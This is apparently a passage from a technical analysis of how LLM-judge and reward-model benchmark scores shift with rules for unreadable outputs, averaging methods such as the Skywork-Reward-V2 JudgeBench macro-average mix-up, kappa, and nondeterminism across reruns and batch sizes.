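| Unreadable outputs | Score | *p* = 0.76, *a* = 0.85 | Compared with a rival at 80% |
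|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | *pa* | 65% | 15 points behind |
| Get half credit | *pa* + (1 − *p*)/2 | 77% | 3 points behind |
| Dropped | *a* | 85% | 5 points ahead |

The rival here has no failures, so it scores 80% under all three rules. Far fewer failures by the first judge would be enough to change the order. If unreadable outputs count as wrong, the first judge falls behind once they make up 6% of its outputs. If they get half credit, it falls behind at 14%. At Yorke's failure rate of 4 in 17,000, the choice of rule makes no visible difference.

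Giving half credit for an unreadable verdict scores the judge as if it had guessed. A permissive parser that mistakes stray letters for verdicts has roughly the same effect if those letters are unrelated to the right answer, but nobody has chosen this rule or knows it is being applied.

Dropping the missing items assumes that the judge would have done equally well on them, which is doubtful if hard items cause more failures. The Gemini pilot provides some evidence that failures weren't spread evenly. On average, 7.6 of every ten runs were readable, yet most items had at least nine readable runs, so the remaining items averaged about six or fewer. One item failed on all ten runs and dropped out of the results. Ayyagari found no identifiable type of prompt behind the failures, so it is unknown whether these items were harder. In the table's example, if every verdict had been readable, the judge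 could have scored anywhere from 65% (all missing items wrong) to 89% (all missing items right).

The *PRIMEAPE* results show the rule changing a ranking of real judges. Mikhailov and colleagues count unreadable verdicts as errors and publish the share of readable ones for each judge, which ranges from 62.7% for Phi-4-mini to 100%. Dividing accuracy by that share gives an estimate of what each judge would have scored if they had dropped the failures instead. Three pairs of neighbours in the accuracy ranking then change places:

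| Judge | Readable verdicts | Accuracy, failures wrong | Accuracy, failures dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 99.2% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.2% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.3% | 46.6% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74.3% | 27.8% | 37.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 62.7% | 25.7% | 41.0% |

The last column is approximate because the published figures are averages over seven languages. The other six judges keep their ranks. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B are nearly tied under one rule but about six points apart under the other.

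Zhang and Martinez directly compared three ways of handling unreadable ratings (counting them as "yes", counting them as "no", or dropping them) and found little difference. The sum of a judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates changed by at most 0.061, which equals about three points of accuracy on a balanced set. For five of the seven judges, it changed by less than 0.02.

This is only partly reassuring, because none of the three rules counts all failures as wrong. Counting every failure as "yes" makes the judge right on correct responses and wrong on incorrect ones, which amounts to half credit on a balanced set. The judge with the most failures was right only about 55% of the time on the balanced set with the standard prompt, so half credit barely changed its average. If 23% of its ratings there were unreadable and counted as wrong, its accuracy would drop from 55% to 42%.

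### More calls, more chances to fail

The three formulas apply to a benchmark like RewardBench, where a judge makes one choice between two answers. JudgeBench's both-orders rule doesn't cover the case where one of the two verdicts is missing. If a missing verdict counts as wrong, a failure in either order makes the whole pair wrong. With the figures from the example, and ignoring position bias, the score would be 65% if failures always hit both orders of the same pair. If failures were independent across calls, the share of pairs with two readable verdicts would be 0.76², or 58%, and the score would fall to 49%. Accepting the one readable verdict would be a much more lenient rule, because the judge would have to be right only once on those pairs.

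When a judge picks the best of four answers on RewardBench 2, the equivalent of half credit is a quarter of a point. Rating each answer separately takes four calls per prompt. If each call had a 24% chance of failing, only a third of prompts would have all four ratings.

The harness then has to assign a value to the missing rating, and any value can help the judge as well as hurt it. If the harness assigns the lowest possible rating, the judge loses the point when the chosen answer's rating is missing, but the point becomes easier to win when a rejected answer's rating is missing, because that answer can no longer outscore the chosen one. The −50 in *RLBFF* has the same effect when the model compares two answers.

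Dropping incomplete items removes more of the data as the number of calls per item grows. Yorke compared setups only on prompts for which every run had a verdict in both orders. This is fairer than letting each judge drop its own failures, because all the setups are compared on the same prompts. Four of the 17,000 calls failed, so this removed at most four of the 500 prompts. If each call had a 24% chance of failing, almost no prompts would have verdicts from all 17 runs in both orders.

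### Is it the judge or the token limit?

There is a good case for counting an unreadable output as wrong. Someone who uses a judge to choose training data needs a verdict, and an explanation that breaks off after 4,096 tokens doesn't give them one. Dropping unreadable outputs would also raise the score of a judge that loops on the hardest pairs, because those pairs would no longer count.

Some failures clearly have nothing to do with the limit. The model that solved a maths problem instead of checking someone else's solution failed at the task, as did gemma-3-1b-it when it wrote 131 characters without a usable verdict. Khalifa and colleagues also reduced failures by training the models, which suggests that the models were at least partly the cause.

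The case against counting unreadable outputs as wrong rests mainly on the Gemini pilot. The failures went away when Ayyagari changed how the judge returned its verdict, and the same model had no failures in *PRIMEAPE*. If a quarter of the pilot's outputs had been counted as wrong, the score would mostly have reflected a minimal reasoning budget and the placement of the verdict at the end of the text. An output limit that is ample for a judge that writes two paragraphs may be too low for one that reasons at length, so using the same limit for every model on a leaderboard isn't necessarily neutral.

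Rerunning the failed items with a higher limit would usually show whether the judge was slow or stuck in a loop, because a slow judge will finish and a looping one will use up the new limit too. In the example with the 80% rival, the first judge would need to be right on at least 64% of the recovered verdicts to rank higher. It was right on 85% of the readable ones, so it could still deserve the higher rank even if the missing items are considerably harder.

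Until someone does that rerun, counting failures as wrong is the better choice for the main score. It measures how the judge performed as configured and doesn't reward leaving hard items unfinished. It is fair to the model only if the leaderboard also reports the failure rate and the settings, because a poor judge can get the same score as a good one whose output limit was too low.

A token limit can distort a result even when every verdict is readable. Ayyagari also capped the answers being compared at 2,048 tokens, which cut off some of the longer Arena-Hard answers. The judges returned valid verdicts on the incomplete text, but how much their rankings disagreed was sensitive to those answers. A count of parse failures wouldn't reveal this, because the answers were cut off before the judges read them.

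## When the same results are averaged differently

Once the harness has marked every item right or wrong, it combines the marks into one score. The micro-average is the share of all items the model got right, so larger categories count for more. The macro-average is the mean of the category scores, so every category counts equally. The two averages can rank two models in opposite orders even though they use the same marks.

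In JudgeBench's GPT-4o set, with its 154 pairs on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding, knowledge makes up 44% of the micro-average and coding 12%, while each makes up 25% of the macro-average. Two imaginary models show what this can do:

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Micro | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 78.4% | 82.5% |
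| Model Y | 85% | 80% | 75% | 75% | 80.8% | 78.8% |

With these category sizes, the macro-average exceeds the micro-average by

0.13 × coding + 0.09 × maths − 0.03 × reasoning − 0.19 × knowledge.

Switching to the macro-average therefore helps models that are better at coding and maths than at knowledge. One extra correct coding pair adds 0.6 points to the macro-average, almost four times as much as one extra knowledge pair. In the micro-average, an extra correct pair from any category adds 0.29 points.

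### The Skywork-Reward-V2 score on JudgeBench

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Skywork AI, introduced eight scalar reward models. In the paper, the best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, scores 83.4% on JudgeBench, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini (high) scores 86.2%.

Zhilin Wang (2025) reported the error in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, a July 2025 blog post mostly about doubts over the model's training data. He pointed out that the paper uses a macro-average, whereas JudgeBench's official code uses a micro-average. When he ran the reward model himself, its micro-average was 82%, above the 80.9% listed for o3-mini (high) on the JudgeBench leaderboard.

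The paper's own table bears him out. It lists a score for each category, and multiplying these by the category sizes gives the number of correct pairs:

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All 350 | Micro | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B-40M | 123 | 77 | 50 | 36 | 286 | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| o3-mini (high) | 104 | 88 | 49 | 42 | 283 | 80.9% | 86.2% |

The difference between 81.7% and Zhilin Wang's 82% probably comes from one pair. He lists the model at 80.5% on knowledge, which is 124 correct pairs instead of 123. That would bring the overall total to 287 correct pairs, or exactly 82.0%.

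The mistake raised the Skywork model's score by 1.7 points but lowered its rank. The score of o3-mini (high), which got every coding pair right, rose by 5.3 points. Liu, Zeng and colleagues wrote that their reward models do worse on average than the best reasoning models, but that isn't true of their top model with the official average. Among the 16 models in the table, seven pairs change order when the average changes. In all seven, a Skywork model is behind on the macro-average and ahead on the micro-average. For example, the version without the "40M" suffix trails o3-mini (medium) by 80.0% to 81.9% on the macro-average but leads by 78.6% to 76.6% on the micro-average.

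Three of the seven involve a mislabeled row. The scores listed for plain "o3-mini" are those Tan and colleagues give for o1-mini, an older model.

These results don't show that the Skywork model is the better judge. Its lead is three pairs out of 350, which could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven, because only o3-mini had to judge each pair correctly in both answer orders.

The paper's main table also mixes the two kinds of average in one column. It lists J1-Llama-70B, a judge trained with reinforcement learning, at 60.0% and GPT-4o at 59.8%, so they appear nearly equal. But the J1-Llama-70B score comes from *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reports the share of all 350 pairs judged correctly, while the GPT-4o score is a macro-average. GPT-4o's official score is 56.6%.

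It is unclear how the mix-up happened, but the paper may have applied RewardBench's rule to JudgeBench. An appendix correctly says that RewardBench averages across categories, but gives no rule for JudgeBench. The error also remained after the blog post. Zhilin Wang complained that the paper didn't test its reward models in reinforcement learning, and a later version mentions such a test but still reports 83.4%.

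The choice of average also reverses the order of two models in JudgeBench's own paper. InternLM2-20B-Reward beats the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on the micro-average, 63.4% to 62.3%, but loses to it on the macro-average, 62.0% to 62.5%.

Pooling data sets also changes the weights. *JudgePanel* (2026) pools JudgeBench's GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets into 620 pairs and excludes unreadable outputs from the total. Judges tend to do worse on answers from their own model, so adding the second set lowers Claude's score most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs and 44.8% on the Claude pairs, while GPT-4o scores 56.6% and 53.9%. Claude leads by almost eight points on the 350 GPT-4o pairs but by only about half a point on all 620, and GPT-4o is ahead if the two sets count equally.

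### How RewardBench weights its items

RewardBench's official score combines the two averages. Each section score is mostly a micro-average of the items in that section, and the official score is the unweighted mean of the four section scores.

The exception is reasoning, which has 447 maths pairs and 984 code pairs (164 in each of six programming languages). Lambert and colleagues give the maths pairs more weight so that maths and code each count for half of the section's score. A model that gets 90% on maths and 98% on code therefore scores 94.0% on reasoning, whereas counting every pair equally would give 95.5%.

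The difference can be larger for weaker models. Allen AI's instructions for the code include the results of an older reward model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, as sample input. The model gets 29.5% on maths and 63.8% on code, so its reasoning score is 46.7% under the official rule and 53.1% with equal weight for every pair.

The same sample shows why the items within a section need weights. The safety section has five subsets. This model is right at least 82% of the time on the four where refusing is better, but only 28.4% of the time on the fifth, where the prompt merely sounds dangerous and answering is better. The fifth subset is also the largest, with 250 of the 740 items. Counting every item equally gives a safety score of 72.2%, while averaging the five subset scores gives 81.6%. A researcher who reran the benchmark and averaged the subset scores would get a section score more than nine points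 too high, even after reproducing every individual verdict correctly.

One item from the ordinary chat section counts as much in the headline score as five and a half code items. Lambert and colleagues chose the sections to balance different abilities, and a micro-average over all 2,985 pairs would have made reasoning almost half of the score. The drawback is that a few chat items can move the ranking more than dozens of code items.

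### What happened without the prior sets

With the older preference test sets (the "prior sets") at half weight, the original headline score was

(chat + chat hard + safety + reasoning + 0.5 × prior sets) / 4.5.

Lambert and colleagues gave the prior sets less weight because they were noisy and their tasks were poorly defined. The section scores in the paper are enough to recompute the headline without them:

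| Model | Prior sets | With prior sets | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 74.3% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 75.3% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 75.1% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| stablelm-2-12b-chat | 48.4% | 77.4% | 81.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 50.3% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| prometheus-8x7b-v2.0 | none | 75.3% | 75.3% |

Dropping the section helps chat models trained with DPO, most of which score close to 50% on it. Stablelm-2-12b-chat gains 3.6 points and passes two reward models that gain only half a point each.

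The Prometheus row is the more serious problem. Prometheus has no score for the prior sets, so its overall score is the mean of the other four sections. Most of the other models' overall scores include the prior sets, which lower them. Prometheus ranks 12th of the 20 models in the paper's table, but 18th when all 20 are scored on the same four sections.

A user posting as Haoxiang-Wang raised this with the maintainers in *Separate Scores*, a post on the leaderboard's discussion page. The user noted that ArmoRM ranked below Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM, which had 89.0% and no prior-set score, although ArmoRM would have had 90.8% without the prior sets. The user asked for a second column that excluded them.

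Under Allen AI's current instructions, only the core set runs by default and the older sets are optional. That change is reasonable, but it means a RewardBench score from early 2024 may be several points lower than a later score for the same model, even if none of the model's verdicts changed.

### RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and PPE

RewardBench 2's headline score is the unweighted mean of its six category scores, although the categories differ in size. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) lists 495 items on focus, 475 on factuality, 441 on safety, 183 on maths and 159 on precise instruction following. Each item on precise instruction following therefore counts about three times as much as one on focus.

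The choice of average matters because models differ widely on instruction following. In the results that Liu, Zeng and colleagues list, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 55.3% in that category and the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 37.2%. Gemini's headline score is slightly higher, at 77.2% compared with 76.7%. A micro-average over the five categories would put Gemini more than four points behind, at about 78.6% compared with 83.0%.

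Those micro-averages leave out the sixth category, ties, because it has a separate scoring rule. The study of cost-effective judges leaves it out for the same reason. Excluding ties can also change the ranking. With ties included, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 75.4% and Allen AI's own 70-billion-parameter reward model scores 76.0%. Without them, Claude leads 77.0% to 73.6%.

When a benchmark has four answers per prompt, evaluators can also split each prompt into three pairs. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports both versions. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B gets 87.6% on best-of-four and 95.0% on the separate pairs. The second figure would look like a new record next to ordinary RewardBench 2 scores.

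RM-Bench can be averaged by difficulty or by subject. Averaging its easy, normal and hard accuracies gives the same result as averaging all nine comparisons, because the three levels are equally large. Its four subjects (chat, maths, code and safety) are not equally large, so the micro- and macro-averages over subjects differ. Models with nearly the same overall score can differ widely on one difficulty level. InternLM2-20B-Reward and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B score 72.1% and 72.2% overall, but 62.8% and 47.8% on the hard comparisons.

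A score on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) may cover both parts of the benchmark or only one. Whitehouse and colleagues give J1-Llama-70B 66.3% on the human preference part, 72.9% on the correctness part and 69.6% overall, the mean of the two. *JudgePanel* uses "PPE" for the 16,038 preference pairs alone. The same judge's "PPE score" could therefore be 66.3% in one paper and 69.6% in another.

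### Raw agreement and kappa

Some researchers want to replace accuracy with a measure that subtracts lucky guesses. The usual one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement between the judge and the labels, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often A, B and tie appear in each. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

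*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Kappa was lower than raw agreement for every judge on every benchmark, by an average of 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. The paper concludes that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad, and recommends kappa as the main score.

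For benchmarks with two possible labels, this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. If the correct answer is A half the time and the judge never returns a tie, chance agreement is 50% however often the judge picks A. Kappa is then 2*a* − 1, where *a* is accuracy, so a judge with 90% accuracy has a kappa of 0.8 and one with 80% has 0.6. Kappa therefore ranks judges in the same order as accuracy, and the gap between the two measures is the judge's error rate. The average error rates in the study are about 21% on JudgeBench and 9% on RewardBench, close to the gaps of 23.7 and 10.2 points. So the gap is wider on JudgeBench mainly because the judges make more mistakes there.

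On MT-Bench, raw agreement and kappa don't cover the same items. Human raters could call a pair a tie, and Norman and colleagues leave those pairs out of raw agreement but appear to include them in kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro has 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511, a gap of about 34 points. With the paper's chance level of one third, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, and a kappa of 0.511 would correspond to about 67% agreement. About half of the gap therefore seems to come from the ties and the other half from the correction for chance.

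Ties probably also explain the most striking change of rank. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 on raw agreement (96.4% to 95.6%) but trails it on kappa (0.841 to 0.875). Correcting for chance can't reverse the order if the labels are balanced. The order would reverse if Gemini gave no A or B verdict on about 5% of pairs and Opus on about 2%, and raw agreement left those pairs out. The reversal would then come from how the two measures treat missing verdicts, an issue that also arises with unreadable outputs.

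Kappa is more useful when the labels are unbalanced. If the correct answer always comes first, a judge that gets 95% accuracy by picking the first answer 95% of the time has a kappa of zero, because chance agreement is also 95%. Norman and colleagues expected kappas near zero on RewardBench because one way of loading the data puts every correct answer first. After they shuffled the answers, the kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. Without shuffling, a column of zero kappas would have revealed the fixed order, which high accuracies alone would not.

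The study also mislabels two of its own averages. An appendix gives the mean gaps for 21 judges as 24.0 points on JudgeBench and 10.4 on RewardBench, but its rows average 23.7 and 10.2. The printed means match those of the 20 judges other than Claude Sonnet 4. A list of the top five judges on RewardBench also omits that model, although its kappa is the second highest, so the authors probably added it late and didn't update every figure.

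Macro-F1 is another alternative to accuracy. A label's F1 score combines the share of a judge's uses of that label that are correct with the share of that label's items the judge finds, and macro-F1 averages these scores over the labels. In *MCJudgeBench* (2026), judges answer "yes", "partial" or "no" to whether an answer meets each of several constraints. Some judges have high accuracy but much lower macro-F1 because they do well on "yes" and badly on the rarer "partial".

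Macro-F1 makes less sense on RewardBench, where *FairJudge* (2026) reports it over A, B and tie, although no pairs there are labelled as ties. If the code gives the tie category an F1 of zero, even a perfect judge scores only 66.7%. If the code ignores the category until a judge declares a tie, a single tie verdict could cut that judge's score by a third.

### Error or choice?

The 83.4% macro-average in the Skywork paper is calculated correctly. The error was to present it as a JudgeBench score beside scores that follow the official rule. Anyone with the category scores and sizes can detect this kind of error without rerunning the model.

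There is a fair case against using a micro-average for JudgeBench. Knowledge has almost four times the weight of coding, at 44% of the pairs, because of which questions GPT-4o answered inconsistently and how many Tan and colleagues then removed at random, not because anyone decided it mattered more. A macro-average is a little noisier, since a quarter of the score depends on 42 coding pairs. At 80% accuracy in every category, its standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the micro-average. That difference is small enough to accept if equal weights suit the purpose better, for instance when choosing a reward model for a system that mostly writes code.

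RewardBench's extra weight for maths, its equal weighting of sections and the removal of the prior sets are also defensible. Ranking Prometheus on four sections among models with five is harder to defend. The table marks the missing score with a dash, but the ranking still compares a four-section average directly with five-section averages.

A paper can report both averages in little space. *TasteBench* (2026), a food science benchmark with 24 categories of 5 to 18 products each, lists micro- and macro-averages side by side for twelve models. The macro-averages are up to 5.5 points lower, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.88. Some models change places, but the top model stays first when the smallest categories are left out.

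## When a rerun gives a different score

Two people can run the same model on the same items, average the results the same way and still get different scores, because the results on some items change between runs. With a scalar reward model, the usual causes are faults in how the software prepares the text, plus a little rounding error. Judges hosted on a provider's servers also vary, even at temperature zero, and their users can do less about it.

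### Three scores for one reward model

Nathan Lambert, who leads RewardBench, described the best-known case in his newsletter, Interconnects. The post is undated, but it must be from spring or early summer 2024, because RewardBench came out that March and the newsletter's *RLHF roundup*, which links back to the post, announces a competition that was to run through July. Some of the code has changed since then.

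A user tested the reward model beaver-7b-v1.0-cost three times on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs. The commands differed only in batch size, the number of texts the model processes at once. Batch size should affect only speed and memory use, but accuracy was 0.429 at a batch size of 1, 0.476 at 2 and 0.480 at 3. The model got 50 more of the 985 pairs right at a batch size of 3 than at 1.

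Lambert first feared a serious bug in RewardBench. After testing several models, he concluded that most of the variation came from the models and from Transformers, the Hugging Face library that runs them.

### The faults behind the numbers

The most dramatic fault was in the Transformers code for DeBERTa, a language model that some older reward models use. The code didn't handle batches correctly. Lambert gave a DeBERTa reward model five copies of one text in a single batch, and it returned five different scores, from −2.74 to −1.98. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the highest and lowest scores amounts to a 68% preference for a text over an exact copy of itself. A working model returned −1.1133 all five times. The DeBERTa code gave no warning or error.

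The truncation fault, which can remove the end marker, occurred in a Mistral-based reward model. Interconnects printed a batch of five texts, two of which had lost their end markers even though the setting that adds them was on.

Padding can make the end of a text harder to find. The tokenizer adds padding tokens to the shorter texts in a batch so that all the texts are equally long. In the Mistral-based model, the padding token and the end marker are the same token, so the code needs a separate list, the attention mask, to tell them apart. A single text needs no padding, so a padding error appears only at larger batch sizes, and its effect depends on which texts share a batch. Lambert switched truncation off and moved the padding to the left, which puts the real end of every text in the last position.

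The user's command also set the wrong chat template, "raw". The RewardBench instructions on PyPI use "pku-align" for this model. Even so, accuracy was 0.4 to 1.9 points higher with "raw" at all four batch sizes that Lambert tried with both templates.

Some public reward models return more than one number. The Mistral-based one does so because its developers trained it to score several qualities separately. If a harness reads the wrong output or uses the wrong template, it will make the same mistake next time, so rerunning the test won't reveal it.

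Rounding can also change the score. In the 16-bit number format fp16, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so adding 1 to 2048 twice gives 2048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2050. A different batch size can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which slightly changes the result. Lambert found that 32-bit numbers reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

A coarser format can also create ties. RewardBench added command-line support for bfloat16 models in July 2024. Between 4 and 8, bfloat16 values are about 0.03 apart, so the two scores in the Schrödinger's cat example, 4.48 and 4.47, would both round to 4.46875, and RewardBench counts a tie as a loss.

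Finally, Accelerate, the data-loading tool that can add or drop items, usually changes the score only slightly. If a harness repeated seven of 985 items to divide them evenly among eight GPUs, an accuracy of 76.4% would change by at most about half a point. This fault is also easy to notice because the harness prints the number of items, which was 985 in all of Lambert's runs.

### Before and after the fixes

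Interconnects gives accuracies for three reward models at several batch sizes:

| Reward model and setup | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, wrong template, user's runs | 42.9% | 47.6% | 48.0% | – | – | 5.1 points |
| Beaver, wrong template, before fixes | 43.1% | – | – | 47.7% | – | 4.6 points |
| Beaver, wrong template, after fixes | 46.6% | 47.8% | 47.9% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 1.4 points |
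| Beaver, correct template | 45.2% | – | 46.0% | 45.6% | 46.1% | 0.9 points |
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | 59.0% | – | – | 59.9% | 60.0% | 1.0 points |
| A strong reward model | 76.4% | – | – | 77.1% | 77.6% | 1.1 points |

Of Lambert's two wrong-template sets, the one that starts at 43.1% is almost certainly from before the truncation and padding fixes, because it nearly matches the user's result. The captions are confusing because they seem to describe both sets as lacking those fixes.

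In the two rows without the fixes, the batch size of 1 is the outlier, and all the larger sizes give about 48%. Yet the average gap between chosen and rejected scores was nearly the same at both sizes Lambert tried (−0.086 and −0.087). Exact ties could explain this. If truncation cuts off the whole answer after a long prompt, the chosen and rejected texts become identical. With a batch size of 1, they would get identical scores, and the harness would count a loss. In larger batches, small numerical differences could break the tie, and the model would win about half of these pairs. A gain of 45 pairs would require about 90 ties. Lambert doesn't discuss this possibility, but counting the pairs with equal scores would test it.

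The result at batch size 1 changed most after the fixes, from 43.1% to 46.6%, so it would have been a poor reference even though it avoids padding.

### Do larger margins help?

Lambert suggested that better reward models separate chosen from rejected answers by a wider margin, which would make their accuracy less sensitive to numerical noise. He added the average margin to the harness's output so that users could check this.

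His own figures don't show the expected pattern. After the fixes, the strong model had an average margin of 2.64, OpenAssistant had 0.82 and Beaver had −0.16 with the correct template. Their accuracies still varied by almost the same amount (11, 10 and 9 pairs out of 985, respectively).

The average margin is a poor guide because most pairs are nowhere near a tie. A verdict changes only if the numerical error is larger than that pair's own margin. The share of verdicts that change is roughly

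(density of margins at zero) × (average size of the error in the margin).

If 10% of a model's pairs have margins between −0.5 and 0.5 and the error averages 0.05, about 0.5% of verdicts will change, or five in 985. Scoring easy pairs further apart would raise a model's average margin without changing the number of close pairs. Raw margins are also hard to compare between models because each model has its own scale.

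Accuracy can also hide some of the changes, because the published totals give only the net effect. If ten pairs change from right to wrong and ten others change from wrong to right, the score stays the same.

The runs after the fixes support the lower end of Lambert's estimate of 1–3% unavoidable error, although they cover only three models and one dataset. Other machines and software versions may add more error. His setup and the user's can be compared directly in only one case, at a batch size of 1 before the fixes, and their results differed by only two pairs.

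An error of this size mattered less when RewardBench was new and most of the top models scored 60–70%. By the time of the Interconnects roundup, the best had passed 90%, which left less room for differences between their scores.

### What has been fixed

Lambert merged the truncation and padding changes and used RewardBench's own code to feed texts to the model, replacing the Hugging Face code. According to the PyPI instructions, the harness now uses the template that comes with the tokenizer, and only older models need one named in the command. A file in the code also lists the settings for each leaderboard model, so someone testing beaver-7b-v1.0-cost today can look up the right template instead of guessing.

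The other faults are harder for RewardBench to fix. The DeBERTa bug was in Transformers, and the number of outputs is part of each uploaded model. In 2025, the first example in the RewardBench instructions was still a DeBERTa reward model, with no batch size in the command and no warning about batching. Anyone unsure whether their version has the bug can repeat Lambert's test with five copies of one text. Rounding error will remain as long as models run in low precision on different hardware.

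### Why temperature zero doesn't make a judge repeatable

Someone who runs a scalar reward model locally can at least keep the batch size constant and record it. With a hosted judge, the provider decides how to batch requests, and often batches them with other customers' requests.

At temperature zero, if the top two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the judge picks. The rest of the explanation then continues from a different word and may lead to a different verdict. In some large models, which parts of the network process a token can also depend on the other requests in the batch. Providers may also send repeated requests to different hardware. In his study of reruns, Ayyagari lists these as likely causes but couldn't test them, because a customer sees only the output.

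If longer explanations give small differences more chances to grow, judges that write less should be more repeatable. Yorke found this pattern with GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. An unchanged rerun gave a different outcome on 18–21% of prompts when the judge reasoned before its verdict, and on 2–7% when it gave only the verdict. The verdict-only judge also called far more ties, so its greater consistency doesn't mean its verdicts were better.

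### Four judges, ten runs each

Ayyagari, who works at Google, tested gemini-2.5-pro and three Claude models as judges on Google's cloud platform. He generated answers from ten chat models once and kept them fixed, so only the judging could vary. On Arena-Hard, each judge compared the ten models' answers to 500 prompts with a baseline model's answers, making 5,000 comparisons. AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts gave 8,050 comparisons. The judges also rated answers to MT-Bench's 80 two-turn prompts from 1 to 10. Each judge ran all three benchmarks ten times at temperature zero, except that Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't finish AlpacaEval 2.

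The flip rate for an item is the share of pairs of runs in which the judge's verdicts differ. The overall flip rate is the average over all items. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If a judge prefers the baseline seven times and the other model three times, 21 of the 45 pairs differ, so the flip rate for that item is 47%. If only one run differs from the other nine, the rate is 20%. A change from a win to a tie also counts as a flip.

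| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Top-3 set changed, Arena-Hard | Top-5 set changed, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 0% | 53% |

The last two columns give the share of run pairs whose top three or top five contained different models. The ranges come from exact ties for third or fifth place.

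Most verdicts were the same in every run. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, any given pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time. This disagreement rate was similar for all four judges (34–40%), so the large differences in their flip rates come mainly from how many items had verdicts that changed at all. Haiku changed its verdict on about 19 of 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons.

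Ayyagari didn't prevent the platform from reusing stored responses, and reuse would make a judge look more stable than it is. The flip rates are therefore lower bounds, and different amounts of reuse could explain part of the gap between Haiku and the others. Gemini also ran with the minimum reasoning budget, and a larger one might raise or lower its flip rate.

On MT-Bench, the comparable measure is how often the order of two models' ratings on a prompt changed. On the first turn, it ranged from 0.74% for Haiku to 14.71% for Sonnet 4.6. Second-turn ratings were less stable, but the judges saw the second turn without the first, so requests such as "revise your previous answer" made little sense.

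Yorke's figure of 21.2% for GPT-4.1's default instructions measures something different from these pairwise flip rates, which are all much lower. Yorke combined the verdicts from both answer orders, each on a five-level scale, and counted any change between a win, a loss and a tie. A slight change in one order could therefore change the result. The two models she compared were also almost evenly matched. As with scalar rewards, close verdicts were more likely to change. Among prompts where the judge had no overall preference in a separate run, 43% changed on a rerun, against about 5% of those with the strongest preferences.

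### Stable scores from unstable verdicts

With Gemini as the judge, the top three and top five models were the same in every run on both pairwise benchmarks, even though about one verdict in twenty differed between any two runs. All four judges also kept the same model in first place on every rerun. Flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out when a benchmark averages hundreds of verdicts.

The size of what remains is easy to estimate. If an item has a probability *p* of a win on each run, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. For an average flip rate *F* over *N* items, the standard deviation of the score between runs is therefore about

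√(*F* / 2*N*).

At Gemini's flip rate on Arena-Hard, this is 0.7 points. The same flip rate would give about 0.8 points on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, or three pairs, which equals the Skywork reward model's lead over o3-mini (high). On RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, it would give 0.3 points.

Noise of this size can change a ranking when the models' scores are close. Haiku was by far the most consistent judge, but its fifth- and sixth-ranked models were exactly tied in three of the ten runs, so even its rare flips were enough to swap them. Gemini reversed the order of Llama-4-Maverick (39.6% win rate) and Llama-3.3-70B (39.3%) on AlpacaEval in four of ten runs. Neither model was near the cutoff for the top three or top five.

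Yorke found a larger jump on a more crowded leaderboard. Three identical runs gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a 0-to-100 scale. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring method, it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. Several neighbouring models scored within about two points of it.

### Why more reruns won't separate most neighbours

Even if the judge's verdicts were repeatable, a ranking would depend on which prompts the benchmark included. Ayyagari measured both sources of uncertainty by resampling. He drew 500 prompts at random from Arena-Hard's 500, allowing repeats, picked one of the ten judge runs for each, and recalculated the scores. He did this 20,000 times and treated two neighbouring models as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in less than 95% of the samples.

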